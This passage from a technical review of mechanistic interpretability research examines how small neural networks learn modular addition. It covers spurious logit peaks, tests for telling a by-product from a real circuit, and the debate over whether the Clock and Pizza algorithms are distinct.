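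The proof is also partly heuristic, as noted in the appendix. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near a crest, and it estimates the chance of a bad set of frequencies from the volume of a region in continuous space. More important for spurious peaks, the model's logits depend only on j − x − y, so the model has no attenuation and cannot produce peaks at 2x and 2y. Its result is about side lobes, and adding frequencies would not remove the peaks at 2x and 2y from a network with shared weights.

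The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and plain fully connected networks on prime and composite moduli from 3 to 4,999 and counted the frequencies each network learned. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely. In networks with one hidden layer and a trainable embedding (a learned list of numbers for each input symbol), the average gap between correct and wrong logits grew with the number of frequencies.

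Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs did not follow this pattern. They learned roughly p/2 frequencies, which is all of them. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. The network that He and colleagues trained also has one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, so it should have no side lobes of any size. A transformer with five frequencies should have side lobes.

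The gap depends on more than the number of frequencies. Deeper networks learned slightly fewer frequencies than shallow ones but had lower loss and larger gaps. McCracken and colleagues suggest that the later layers repeat the first layer's computation, which strengthens the correct answer.

### Removing frequencies and phases

He et al. tested both parts of their diversification condition on networks built by formula, with p = 23 and a stated budget of 128 neurons. They first restricted the frequencies and kept the phases evenly spread. They measured cross-entropy loss, the average negative log of the correct answer's probability. A uniform guess among 23 answers has a loss of 3.14.

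| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All 11 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The averages cover every possible choice of that many frequencies. Side lobes would produce this trend, but the experiment probably changed more than the number of frequencies. With one frequency, the squared-activation formula gives a loss of 1.64 if that frequency keeps only its usual eleventh of the neurons, about 12 of the 128, and about 0.55 if all 128 neurons have that frequency. So the networks with fewer frequencies seem to have had fewer working neurons too, which exaggerates the benefit of adding frequencies.

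With all eleven frequencies, the side lobes are gone and almost all the remaining loss comes from the peaks at 2x and 2y. The formula gives a loss of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ from those two peaks alone, close to the measured loss.

He and colleagues then kept all the frequencies and restricted the phases to part of the circle. When the phases covered only 0 to 0.4π, the loss was 4.82, worse than a uniform guess. This happened because every neuron's contribution includes a wave, 2 cos(ωj + 2φ), that averaging normally removes. The wave does not contain x + y, so when it survives it raises the logits of much the same answers for all inputs. With phases from 0 to 0.4π, the wave peaks at 22 according to the formula, and for 5 + 12 this lifts the logit for 22 above the logit for the correct answer, 17.

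Widening the range of phases does not always lower the loss. The loss was 0.002 for phases from 0 to 0.8π and 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for 0 to 1.2π, but it rose to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for 0 to 1.6π before dropping to 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the full circle. The size of the unwanted wave depends on how evenly the doubled phases are spread. About 16% of the wave remains after averaging over 0 to 1.2π, compared with 19% over 0 to 1.6π.

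The table compares the peaks. Heights at 2x and 2y are measured from the constant offset, and side-lobe heights from zero.

| Type of peak | Position | Height relative to the correct peak | Cause | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled-input peak, squared activation | 2x and 2y | 1/2 | Self terms of a neuron with shared input weights | Separate weights with independent phases |
| Doubled-input peak, ReLU | 2x and 2y, with dips of 1/15 at 3x − y and 3y − x | 1/3 | Unequal attenuation of the frequencies | Separate weights with independent phases |
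| Side lobe | Fixed distances from x + y | 0.58 for frequencies 1 and 5, 0.91 for 1 and 2 (p = 23) | Too few frequencies | More frequencies, or a better choice of them |
| Peak from uneven phases | Much the same answers for all inputs | Can exceed 1 | Unwanted waves that fail to cancel | A more even spread of phases, or more neurons if the phases are random |

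## How to test whether a secondary peak reflects a computation

A network that adds could also contain a real circuit for doubling. Suppose the squared network had 23 extra neurons, one for each number. The neuron for 5 has an input weight of 1 for 5 and 0 for every other number, and its output weight raises only the answer 10. The neuron for 6 raises only 12 in the same way, and so on. For 5 + 12, these lookup neurons would raise 10 and 1, where the self terms already produce peaks, so a plot of the logits would differ only in the height of those peaks.

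Several tests can help distinguish a by-product from a circuit like this. The easiest require only extra runs of the unchanged network, while the hardest require a formula for what each neuron does. Some tests give the same result in both cases, so it helps to work out what each explanation predicts before running them.

### Hold one input fixed

The simplest test is to fix x at 5, run the network with every value of y, and look at each set of logits separately. The possible peaks move in different ways:

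| y | Correct answer | Peak at 2x | Peak at 2y | Nearest side lobes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 16 and 18 |
| 13 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 17 and 19 |
| 14 | 19 | 10 | 5 | 18 and 20 |

In the idealised squared network, the peak at 10 stands 5.75 units above the other wrong answers for every y except 5, where 10 is the correct answer. Because the peak stays at 10 as y changes, it does not depend on the particular pair of inputs. This rules out a side lobe, which would move with the answer, and a memorised mistake about 5 + 12, which would disappear when y changed. The lookup neurons could still explain the peak, since they raise 10 whenever 5 is one of the inputs.

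Testing for a peak at 2x takes more than a few values of y. If x is 5 and y is 4 or 6, the correct answer is 9 or 11, and a side lobe next to it also lands on 10, which is 2x. The analyst should vary x as well, because a peak at 2x moves two places each time x goes up by one, while a peak caused by uneven phases stays at much the same answers whatever the inputs are.

### Run the network on one number

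To test whether the peak at 10 comes from combining 5 with 12, an analyst can run the network without y. With one-hot inputs, each neuron then receives only its weight for 5. In the idealised squared network, only the self term of x remains, and the logit is 5.5 at 10 and −0.25 everywhere else, in the same units of aN/2 as before. The network's top answer is therefore 10 even without a second number to add. In a network with separate weights and independent phases for the two inputs, like Gromov's, the same run should give almost flat logits.

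The lookup neurons would pass this test too. Training also never included a number on its own, so a real network with biases or attention might respond to one in ways that have little to do with its normal operation. The pair (5, 5) avoids that problem because it belongs to the task, but a peak at 10 would prove nothing because 10 is the correct answer. The run on (5, 5) becomes useful when the analyst subtracts it from another run.

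Let f(x, y) stand for the full set of logits for a pair. The subtraction control is

f(x, y) − f(x, x)/4 − f(y, y)/4.

The calculations for this control are derivations from the networks' formulas, not published results. In a squared neuron that receives A from x and B from y, the control gives

(A + B)² − (2A)²/4 − (2B)²/4 = 2AB.

The subtraction leaves only the cross term. For 5 + 12, the logit at 17 becomes 10.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 11. The logit at 10 becomes 4.75 − 5.5 + 0.25 = −0.5. The same happens at 1, and the other twenty answers also end up at −0.5. The subtraction therefore removes both spurious peaks exactly, and the correct answer stands out more than before.

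The algebra works neuron by neuron, so it holds for any squared two-layer network without biases, whatever its weights. The subtraction would therefore also remove the peaks produced by lookup neurons. A successful subtraction shows that the extra peaks come from terms that depend on only one input, and that the peak at 17 doesn't depend on those terms. Detecting a separate circuit requires comparing the peak heights. Self terms alone make the spurious peaks exactly half as high as the correct one, and lookup neurons would make them higher than that.

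### Why the subtraction fails for ReLU

ReLU has no identity that isolates the product of A and B. The table shows the control applied to the idealised ReLU network for 5 + 12, with each frequency's full wave again given a height of 1. The last column shows an alternative, which subtracts the average logits over all y with x fixed at 5 and the average logits over all x with y fixed at 12.

| Candidate answer | ReLU logit | After subtracting a quarter of each same-input run | After subtracting the two averages |
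|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6.83 | 7.08 | 7.04 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.93 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| 3 and 8 | −0.98 | −0.73 | −0.77 |
| 19 and 15 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Each of the other 16 | −0.61 to −0.43 | −0.36 to −0.18 | −0.40 to −0.22 |

The quarter subtraction removes too much and leaves dips at 10 and 1. An analyst who did not expect these dips might conclude that the network suppresses the doubled inputs. Subtracting the runs on 5 alone and 12 alone would remove even more. A ReLU neuron's output doubles when its input doubles, so each of those runs equals half a same-input run, and the logit at 10 would drop to −3.3.

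The averages do better, bringing 10 and 1 level with most other wrong answers. In the squared network they give exactly the same result as the original control. However, they require a run for every y and every x. The dips at 3 and 8 remain in the ReLU network because those dips depend on both inputs.

### Remove frequencies

The next group of tests changes the network or its output. The standard examples are two measures that Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2023 to track their transformer's training. They took the logits for all 113 × 113 input pairs and wrote them as a sum of waves in x and y. For *restricted loss*, they kept only a constant and the waves in x + y at the five frequencies the finished network uses, then measured the loss. For *excluded loss*, they removed those five frequencies and kept everything else.

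Excluded loss relies on memorised answers having no simple wave pattern. They are spread thinly over all the frequencies, so deleting five frequencies should do little damage to a network that memorises, but should ruin one that uses those five to add. Nanda and colleagues measured excluded loss on the training examples, where memorising and adding can both give the right answer.

During the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, excluded loss fell along with training loss, as expected from memorisation. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was therefore moving from memorised answers to addition before test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

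In four more networks trained from different starting weights, removing the main frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers. Keeping the main frequencies and removing all the others lowered the loss to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

This kind of deletion can mislead when applied to a peak at 2x. The self term of a neuron with frequency k adds the wave cos(ω(2x − j)) to the logits. As a function of the inputs, this wave has frequency 2k in x and does not vary with y. Deleting frequency k from the logits therefore removes the peak at x + y but leaves the one at 2x, unless 2k is deleted too. The surviving peak would seem to come from an independent circuit. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, none of the five frequencies is double another modulo 113, so this could happen there if the self terms were large. The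 self terms are probably small, though, because the only sizeable components of the logits were products of a wave in x and a wave in y.

The analyst can avoid this problem by deleting frequency k from the input weights, before the nonlinearity, which removes it from both peaks at once. The lookup neurons would lose little, because a weight list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere contains every frequency equally.

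### Compare with random removals

Removing almost anything from a network can lower its accuracy, so the drop needs a comparison. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, provided one for networks that add modulo 31 with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. They ranked the 15 frequencies by their strength in the first layer's input weights, then kept or removed the strongest. As a control they kept or removed the same number at random, with 20 random draws per network. These are the average accuracies on unseen pairs for five networks trained in the usual way:

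| Number of frequencies | Keep the strongest | Keep random ones | Remove the strongest | Remove random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |

The evidence is the difference between 44% after removing these four frequencies and 83% after removing four random ones. The drop to 44% is not enough without this control, because removing eight random frequencies has the same effect. Sager and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in every network, for every number of removed frequencies from 2 to 14.

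The control matches the number of frequencies but not their strength. The strongest frequencies by definition account for more of the weights, so removing them is a larger change. A stricter control would remove random parts of the weights with the same total strength. To test a secondary peak, the analyst would need to record its height as well as accuracy, since a spurious peak can vanish without changing any of the network's answers.

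Sager and colleagues also looked for a second computation in the logits of the normally trained networks. They fitted waves in x + y − j to these logits, and the waves accounted for 57% of the variation. The remainder had a correlation of only 0.235 between networks with different starting weights, so they saw little evidence of a second computation that the networks share. This result doesn't rule out a second computation that differs from network to network.

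A higher correlation between the remainders would not have proved that the networks perform a second computation. In the idealised squared network, the waves in x + y − j account for exactly two thirds of the variation in the logits, and the self terms account for the other third. That third would be the same in every network that uses the same input weights for both x and y, whatever its starting values, so the remainders would match perfectly without any second computation. Sager and colleagues' networks have separate weights for x and y, so they should not have this problem.

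The remainder is also hard to interpret when a second computation does exist. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, split the logits of transformers into waves in x + y − j and a remainder, and used the remainder to measure memorisation. They warn that the split is imperfect. On training examples, memorisation and addition both raise the correct answer's logit, so the waves absorb some of the memorised part. This is probably why the remainder had a large negative logit for the correct answer in some networks.

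### Swap the activation function

Another test keeps the trained weights and changes only the activation function. He and colleagues trained their 23-number network with ReLU and then ran it with other functions of the weighted sum z. The last column of the table shows predictions for the idealised network, not measurements.

| Activation when running the network | Accuracy | Loss | Predicted height of the peaks at 2x and 2y, relative to the correct peak |
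|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1/3 |
| Absolute value of z | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1/3 |
| z² | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1/2 |
| z⁴ | 1.000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2/3 |
| z⁸ | 1.000 | 0.051 | 4/5 |
| z | 0.041 | 4.246 | No peaks |
| z³ | 0.036 | 3.891 | No peaks |

Chance accuracy is 1/23, or 0.043. The functions that work all have an even part, one that gives the same value for z and −z. The functions z and z³ have none. He et al. conclude that the trained weights rely on the even part of ReLU, which agrees with the phase argument, in which the odd part averages to zero.

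The failure with z is weak evidence for this conclusion, because no set of weights could have succeeded. With that activation, every logit is a term that depends on x plus a term that depends on y, and such sums can't give the correct answer the highest logit for every pair. (If they did, the correct answer's logit would exceed the average logit for every pair, but the two have equal totals over all pairs.) The failure with z³ is more informative, because cubing a sum produces products of A and B.

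Swapping the activation can also detect lookup neurons. If the activation is the n-th power of the absolute value of z, the idealised network should have peaks at 2x and 2y that are n/(n + 2) as high as the correct one. A lookup neuron has a weighted sum of 0 or 1 when the inputs differ, and raising either number to a power leaves it unchanged. Its contribution would therefore stay the same while those of all the other neurons changed. With z or z³, the peaks from self terms should vanish, leaving those from lookup neurons.

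Accuracy cannot show which of these happened. Suppose a network lost the ability to add but still doubled both inputs. It would be right for the 23 equal pairs and wrong for the other 506, so its accuracy would be exactly 1/23, the same as guessing. The measured accuracies of 0.041 and 0.036 are slightly lower, which is weak evidence against a surviving doubling circuit. Examining the logits would distinguish these possibilities, but He and colleagues report only accuracy and loss for this experiment. The rise in loss from z² to z⁸ is consistent with the prediction of taller spurious peaks, though changing the power also changes the overall scale of the logits.

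### Replace the neurons with a formula

The most demanding test requires a complete formula for what the neurons compute. The analyst replaces the neurons' real values with values from the formula and runs the rest of the network as usual. If the formula leaves out something important, performance should drop.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the values of 433 of the 512 neurons in their transformer with formulas, each made of sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of two of them. The loss rose by only 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷. In a stricter version, they kept only the parts of each formula that are waves in x + y, and the loss fell to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸, 77% below its original value.

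Products of two cosines include the square of a single input's cosine. This self term can produce a peak at 2x, and the stricter formula excludes it. The lower loss is therefore evidence against the midpoint explanation, which needs the doubled values. The stricter formula also removes other unwanted parts, so the improvement does not show how large the self terms were.

The result of a replacement test can depend heavily on details of the formula, such as the size of one term. One analyst studied a small transformer that had learned to subtract two-digit numbers with 99.94% accuracy. Replacing the inputs to its neurons with a fitted formula, a linear term in x − y plus a cosine for each number, reduced accuracy only to 99.92%. The analyst then proposed a formula for the neurons' outputs after ReLU, which added a product of the two cosines. This formula was plausible and similar to what others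 had found for addition, but with the fitted values in place, accuracy fell to 19.79%. Multiplying the product term by 2π raised accuracy to 98.79%.

The recovery supports the claim that the transformer needs the product term and that the fit had made this term too weak. It does not confirm the formula, because the analyst chose the factor of 2π after the first attempt failed and had no derivation for it. A factor of 5 or 8 might have worked as well. The loss also remained five times that of the original network. A fairer test would choose the factor on one network and apply it unchanged to another trained from different starting weights.

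The collapse also shows that a formula can match the neurons' values closely and still leave out something the network uses. Fitting makes the average error over those values small, but the output layer may depend on a component that contributes little to that average.

### What ablation can create or hide

Any test that alters the inside of a network can put it into a state that never occurs in normal use. When Nanda and colleagues set the outputs of all the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3. A network that had only lost its information about the inputs could guess uniformly, which would give a loss of 4.73. At a loss of 24.3, the correct answer typically gets a probability of about 3 in 100 billion, so the damaged network was confidently wrong. Raised logits in such a state may not correspond to anything in the intact network.

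Ablation can produce a spurious peak. If an analyst deleted every neuron of the idealised squared network except those with phases from 0 to 0.4π, the wave that averaging normally removes would raise the logit for 22 above the logit for 17, the correct answer to 5 + 12. The analyst might mistake this peak for evidence of a second process that the deleted neurons had been suppressing.

Replacing a component's output with its average value instead of zero usually keeps the network closer to its normal state. Nanda and colleagues tried both on a connection that bypasses the neurons of their transformer. Neither replacement changed accuracy, but the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with averages. The difference between the two is small, but the connection was also unimportant.

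The size of an ablation's effect depends on how many neurons the network uses for the computation. Sager and colleagues trained a second set of networks with a modified learning rule that gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size. They found the same wave-based addition in both sets, but the normally trained networks relied on about 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons and the modified ones on about 254. When the researchers repeatedly deleted the neuron whose removal did the most damage, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the normal networks and 61 in the modified ones. Judging each neuron's role by the damage from deleting it would therefore make the two sets look different, even though they add in the same way.

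A small effect can also result from *self-repair*, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. Layer normalisation, which many language models use to rescale the internal state to a standard size, can cause this without a backup circuit. Suppose two components at right angles to each other have lengths 3 and 4, so that their sum has length 5. Normalisation divides both by 5, which leaves the shorter one with a length of 0.6. If the analyst deletes the longer one, normalisation divides the shorter one by 3, and its length rises to 1. Its effect on the logits grows by two thirds, although the component itself has not changed.

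Self-repair cannot affect He and colleagues' two-layer networks, because only a weighted sum follows the neurons. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has no layer normalisation, and they deleted frequencies from the logits, so no later step could compensate. Deeper networks are more susceptible to self-repair. McCracken and colleagues suggest that later layers repeat the first layer's addition. If they are right, a peak could survive the deletion of the neurons that first produced it.

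One check is to compare the effect of deleting a component with its direct logit attribution. If the component's own output adds 3 units to a peak, but deleting the component lowers the peak by only 1, changes in later components have restored the other 2. The analyst can confirm this by repeating the deletion while holding every later component at its value in the intact network. The peak should then fall by the full 3 units.

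## When different algorithms produce similar logits

A peak at 2x might mean that a network does something besides adding. Researchers have also used logits for the harder task of identifying which algorithm a network uses to add. They proposed two algorithms for modular addition, Clock and Pizza. It seemed possible to tell them apart by their logits until a later study found Pizza networks whose logits look like Clock's.

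### Clock and Pizza step by step

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave both algorithms their names. Clock is their name for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found in their transformer. For a frequency with angular form ω, it has three steps:

1. Place x on a circle at the point (cos ωx, sin ωx), and y at (cos ωy, sin ωy).
2. Multiply the coordinates. By the usual identities, cos ωx cos ωy − sin ωx sin ωy is cos(ω(x + y)), and cos ωx sin ωy + sin ωx cos ωy is sin(ω(x + y)). Together they give the point for x + y.
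3. Compare this point with the point for each candidate j, which gives j a logit of cos(ω(x + y − j)).

Pizza also starts from two points on the circle, but it never multiplies one input by the other:

1. Place x and y on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points. It lies at the angle ω(x + y)/2, at a distance of cos(ω(x − y)/2) from the centre. If this number is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre.
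3. Double the angle with absolute values, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The result is the point for x + y, pulled towards the centre by the factor |cos(ω(x − y)/2)|.
4. Compare this point with each candidate, which gives j a logit of |cos(ω(x − y)/2)| · cos(ω(x + y − j)).

The Pizza formula is the weakened wave that ReLU neurons with shared input weights produce. It fails when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a network that uses only this circle cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

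### Telling the algorithms apart by their logits

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. A transformer's attention mixes information from different input positions, normally in proportions that depend on the inputs. One network had this ordinary attention. The other used fixed, equal proportions, so it could not multiply the inputs together before they reached the neurons.

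The correct answer's logit depended on x − y in the network with constant attention, as the Pizza formula requires, but not in the one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues defined *distance irrelevance* to measure this. It is the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference x − y, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value of 0 means that the difference alone determines the correct logit. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. The researchers give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for Clock.

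This measure is undefined for an ideal Clock network, whose correct logit never varies, because it would divide zero by zero. A high score in a real network therefore comes from variation that the Clock formula does not predict. In the network with ordinary attention, some of that variation depended on x + y, which surprised the researchers.

Their other test, *gradient symmetry*, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of x and y. For each embedding, they calculated the direction of change that raises the logit fastest. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and candidate answer. In Pizza the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the directions are identical and the score is 100%. The network with constant attention scored 99.37%, but this high score is weak evidence for any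 particular algorithm, because equal attention to both inputs almost guarantees it.

The network with ordinary attention scored 33.36%. The Clock formula implies that the cosine for a single pair is cos(ω(x − y)), which averages to zero over all pairs. The network's score was well below Pizza's but above zero, so the network was not a pure Clock either.

The researchers also intervened on the embeddings, keeping only one circle at a time. With a single circle, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of x − y. The other network's accuracy did not depend on x − y. For the isolated circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in all the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The Clock formula can fit this well despite being wrong because the two formulas overlap.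 When Sager and colleagues generated artificial Pizza logits, Clock waves explained 81% of their variation.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers whose attention ranged from constant to ordinary and found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as attention became more ordinary. But the two algorithms did not account for most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

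### The same factor behind both signs

The dependence of the correct logit on x − y and the raised scores at 2x and 2y both come from the attenuation factor. The constant-attention network had its main circles at frequencies 3, 15 and 17. For the inputs 5 and 15, the factor almost removes frequency 3 and leaves only 13% of frequency 15. These two frequencies would have lowered the scores of the doubled inputs, 10 and 30. The following values come from the formulas, with each full wave given a height of 1:

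| Formula | Logit of 20, the correct answer to 5 + 15 | Logit of 10 and 30 | Correct logit when the inputs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 3.00 | −1.23 | 3.00 |
| Pizza | 1.09 | 0.53 | 3.00 |
| Pizza with a compensating wave | 1.61 | −0.52 | 1.73 |

Pizza lowers the correct logit by almost two thirds and makes the negative score of the doubled inputs positive. With only three frequencies, side lobes elsewhere can be higher than the scores at 10 and 30, so an analyst might notice that the correct logit changes but see no peak at 2x. With all frequencies at equal strength, the peaks are obvious, but in a squared network the correct logit is the same for every pair of different inputs.

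### Pizza networks with Clock-like logits

*Modular addition without black-boxes* reports a complication for transformers with constant attention, described in the last row of the table. These transformers should be Pizza networks, but in the main one, the Clock formula fitted the logits better (R² of 0.98) than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.86).

The explanation lies in a weaker second wave inside each neuron. Across the networks that the researchers trained from different starting weights, about 84% of neurons had their second-largest wave at exactly twice the main frequency. Its phase was usually close to twice the main phase plus half a turn. If the main wave is cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ), the second one is

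−ε [cos(2ωx + 2φ) + cos(2ωy + 2φ)],

where ε is its height relative to the main wave. The z/2 half of ReLU, in which the main wave averages out, passes the second wave on. Its phase of 2φ cancels the 2φ in the output weight, so it adds the following to the logit of j, on average per neuron:

−(ε/4) [cos(ω(2x − j)) + cos(ω(2y − j))] = −(ε/2) cos(ω(x − y)) · cos(ω(x + y − j)).

The left-hand side is a pair of negative waves at 2x and 2y, which push down the spurious peaks. The right-hand side shows how the correct answer benefits. When the attenuation factor is close to zero, cos(ω(x − y)) is close to −1, so the second wave adds a positive wave centred on x + y in the cases where Pizza has almost none.

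By the ReLU calculation given earlier, a small wave with ε = 0.18 would be enough to cancel the peaks at 2x and 2y, though the small dips further out would remain. A wave of this height makes up about 3% of the variation in a neuron's weighted sum. This is consistent with the main network, where the largest frequency accounted for more than 96% of that variation in most neurons. With exact cancellation, the Clock formula should explain 99% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula 82%, close to the measured 98% and 86%.

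The researchers also split ReLU(z) into its two halves, z/2 and |z|/2. The contribution from |z|/2 alone fit Pizza better than Clock, with an R² of 0.99 versus 0.85, which reversed the result for the total. So the Pizza computation is present, but the z/2 contribution from the same neurons obscures it in the total.

Zhong and colleagues had already found circles at double frequency, which they called accompanying pizzas, and showed that these help with opposite inputs. They concluded that the extra circles play no significant role in the final predictions, because the circles alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7%. But accuracy is a poor measure of how much a component changes the logits. Isolating a circle also removes its accompanying pizza, which probably explains why the Pizza formula fitted their isolated logits so well.

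Distance irrelevance should still be low in a compensated network. The correct logit varies less, but the remaining variation still depends on x − y. The same logits can therefore be classified as Pizza by distance irrelevance and as Clock by R².

### A guarantee computed from the weights

One can check a formula for a network's logits by running the network on every input, without understanding how it produces them. A *compact proof* uses a proposed explanation of how the network works to derive a guarantee about its behaviour from the weights, with much less computation than running every input. If the explanation misses most of what the weights do, the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

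*Modular addition without black-boxes* applies this to the |z|/2 half of the neurons. For each frequency, the sum over neurons approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes a rectangle whose width comes from its weights and whose height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the error within a rectangle is at most twice the distance from that phase. Adding up these errors, plus a small allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, takes one pass through the neurons. The resulting bound holds for all 59 × 59 × 59 combinations of x, y and j.

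For the four main frequencies, the proven upper bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bounds support the account because any bound below 100% rules out the neurons computing something unrelated to the integral. They are loose because the proof treats every error as if it pointed in the same direction, while many of the errors in the network cancel.

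The guarantee covers the main frequency, the Pizza part of the account. The evidence for the compensating wave comes from the measured phases and the two R² comparisons.

### The claim that Clock and Pizza are one mechanism

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the networks classified as Clock and Pizza use the same algorithm. Their main evidence is the input to the neurons. The neurons of one frequency would receive points on a circle if attention had already multiplied the coordinates, as in Clock, and points spread over a disc if it had only added them, as in Pizza.

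The researchers downloaded the two types of trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the neurons' inputs formed a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The supposed Clock neurons also responded most strongly when x and y were close together, a sign of attenuation.

They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The resulting distributions for constant and ordinary attention were about 0.03 apart on a statistical measure of distance. Both were between 0.17 and 0.20 away from the distribution for a network that receives the embeddings of x and y side by side and so has separate weights for them.

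In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also report that both kinds of transformer contain both patterns. First-layer neurons add waves, as in Pizza, while products of waves, as in Clock, appear in later layers and in the logits.

McCracken and colleagues describe the common algorithm as an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of nearby positions on its own circle, and only the correct answer belongs to all the groups. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways to implement the same algorithm.

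Someone defending the distinction could reply that any network that turns two positions on a circle into the position of their sum uses the same algorithm if the description is general enough, but that Zhong and colleagues were asking a narrower question. They explicitly defined Pizza by the attenuation in the output, not by the internal circuit. Although both networks contain the same disc, they still differ on that measure, 0.17 against 0.85, and still give different results when only one circle is left.

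The proof in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that Clock's circle cannot occur also assumes much of its conclusion. It starts from neurons whose input is one wave in x plus one wave in y, which excludes products. That assumption needs support from measurements, and the measurements are mixed. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also received a wave in x + y, the product that Clock needs. The researchers interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

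Their own tests of the older measures are also less favourable to the claim. Transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetry and 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance, although the two groups overlapped on both measures. In the main text, they call these transformers nearly the same as a network that simply adds the embeddings, but in an appendix they conclude that the transformers "are far from vector addition".

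The evidence makes it hard to argue that a transformer with ordinary attention does all the multiplication in attention and leaves nothing for the neurons to do, but it doesn't rule out a role for attention. The network's gradient symmetry is 33%, where a pure Clock would score zero. One would expect such a score if attention and the neurons each did part of the computation.

### What distance irrelevance detects

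Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested networks without attention. Distance irrelevance was low in networks that add the embeddings and high in those that receive them side by side. Neither kind can multiply coordinates before the neurons. The researchers conclude that the older measures detect only whether a neuron has the same phase for both inputs. This agrees with the formulas, because the attenuation averages out when each input has its own independent phase.

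Sager and colleagues trained modulo-31 networks with many different learning rules, using separate weights for x and y. In the first set of checks, every network had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, higher than the original Clock network's 0.85. They conclude that none of the networks uses Pizza.

The scores rule out attenuation that depends on x − y, but they are poor evidence for Clock. If the correct logits varied purely at random, 31 pairs for each difference would give a score of about 0.98 or 0.99, depending on how one calculates the standard deviation, and the networks scored the same. Their logits also varied a lot in ways that neither formula explains. Clock waves explained 57% of the logits' variation under the usual learning rule, 42% under the rule with equal learning signals, and 90% under a rule based on feedback control.

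Sager and colleagues also checked whether adding Pizza waves improved the fit. The gain was at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. This check would miss a Pizza network with full compensation, because the second wave removes almost all of the difference between its logits and Clock's. The gain for such a network, calculated from the formulas, would be only about 0.0005. Distance irrelevance would detect the network if its correct logits contained little noise.

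### A similar dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set in which combining any two members gives a member of the set, one member changes nothing, and every member can be undone. The six ways to rearrange three books on a shelf also form a group, since one rearrangement followed by another is still a rearrangement.

Two of the six rearrangements leave the third book where it is. These two form a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the larger one. The six divide into three pairs, according to whether they send the third book to the first, second or third place. Each pair is a *coset* of the subgroup.

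A *representation* assigns a matrix to each rearrangement, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. The simplest useful one assigns the number −1 to the three rearrangements that swap two books and +1 to the other three. Two swaps in a row produce one of the other three, which matches (−1) × (−1) = +1. Another representation uses 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones that record where each book goes. The sum along the diagonal of such a matrix, called the *character*, is the number of books that stay in place.

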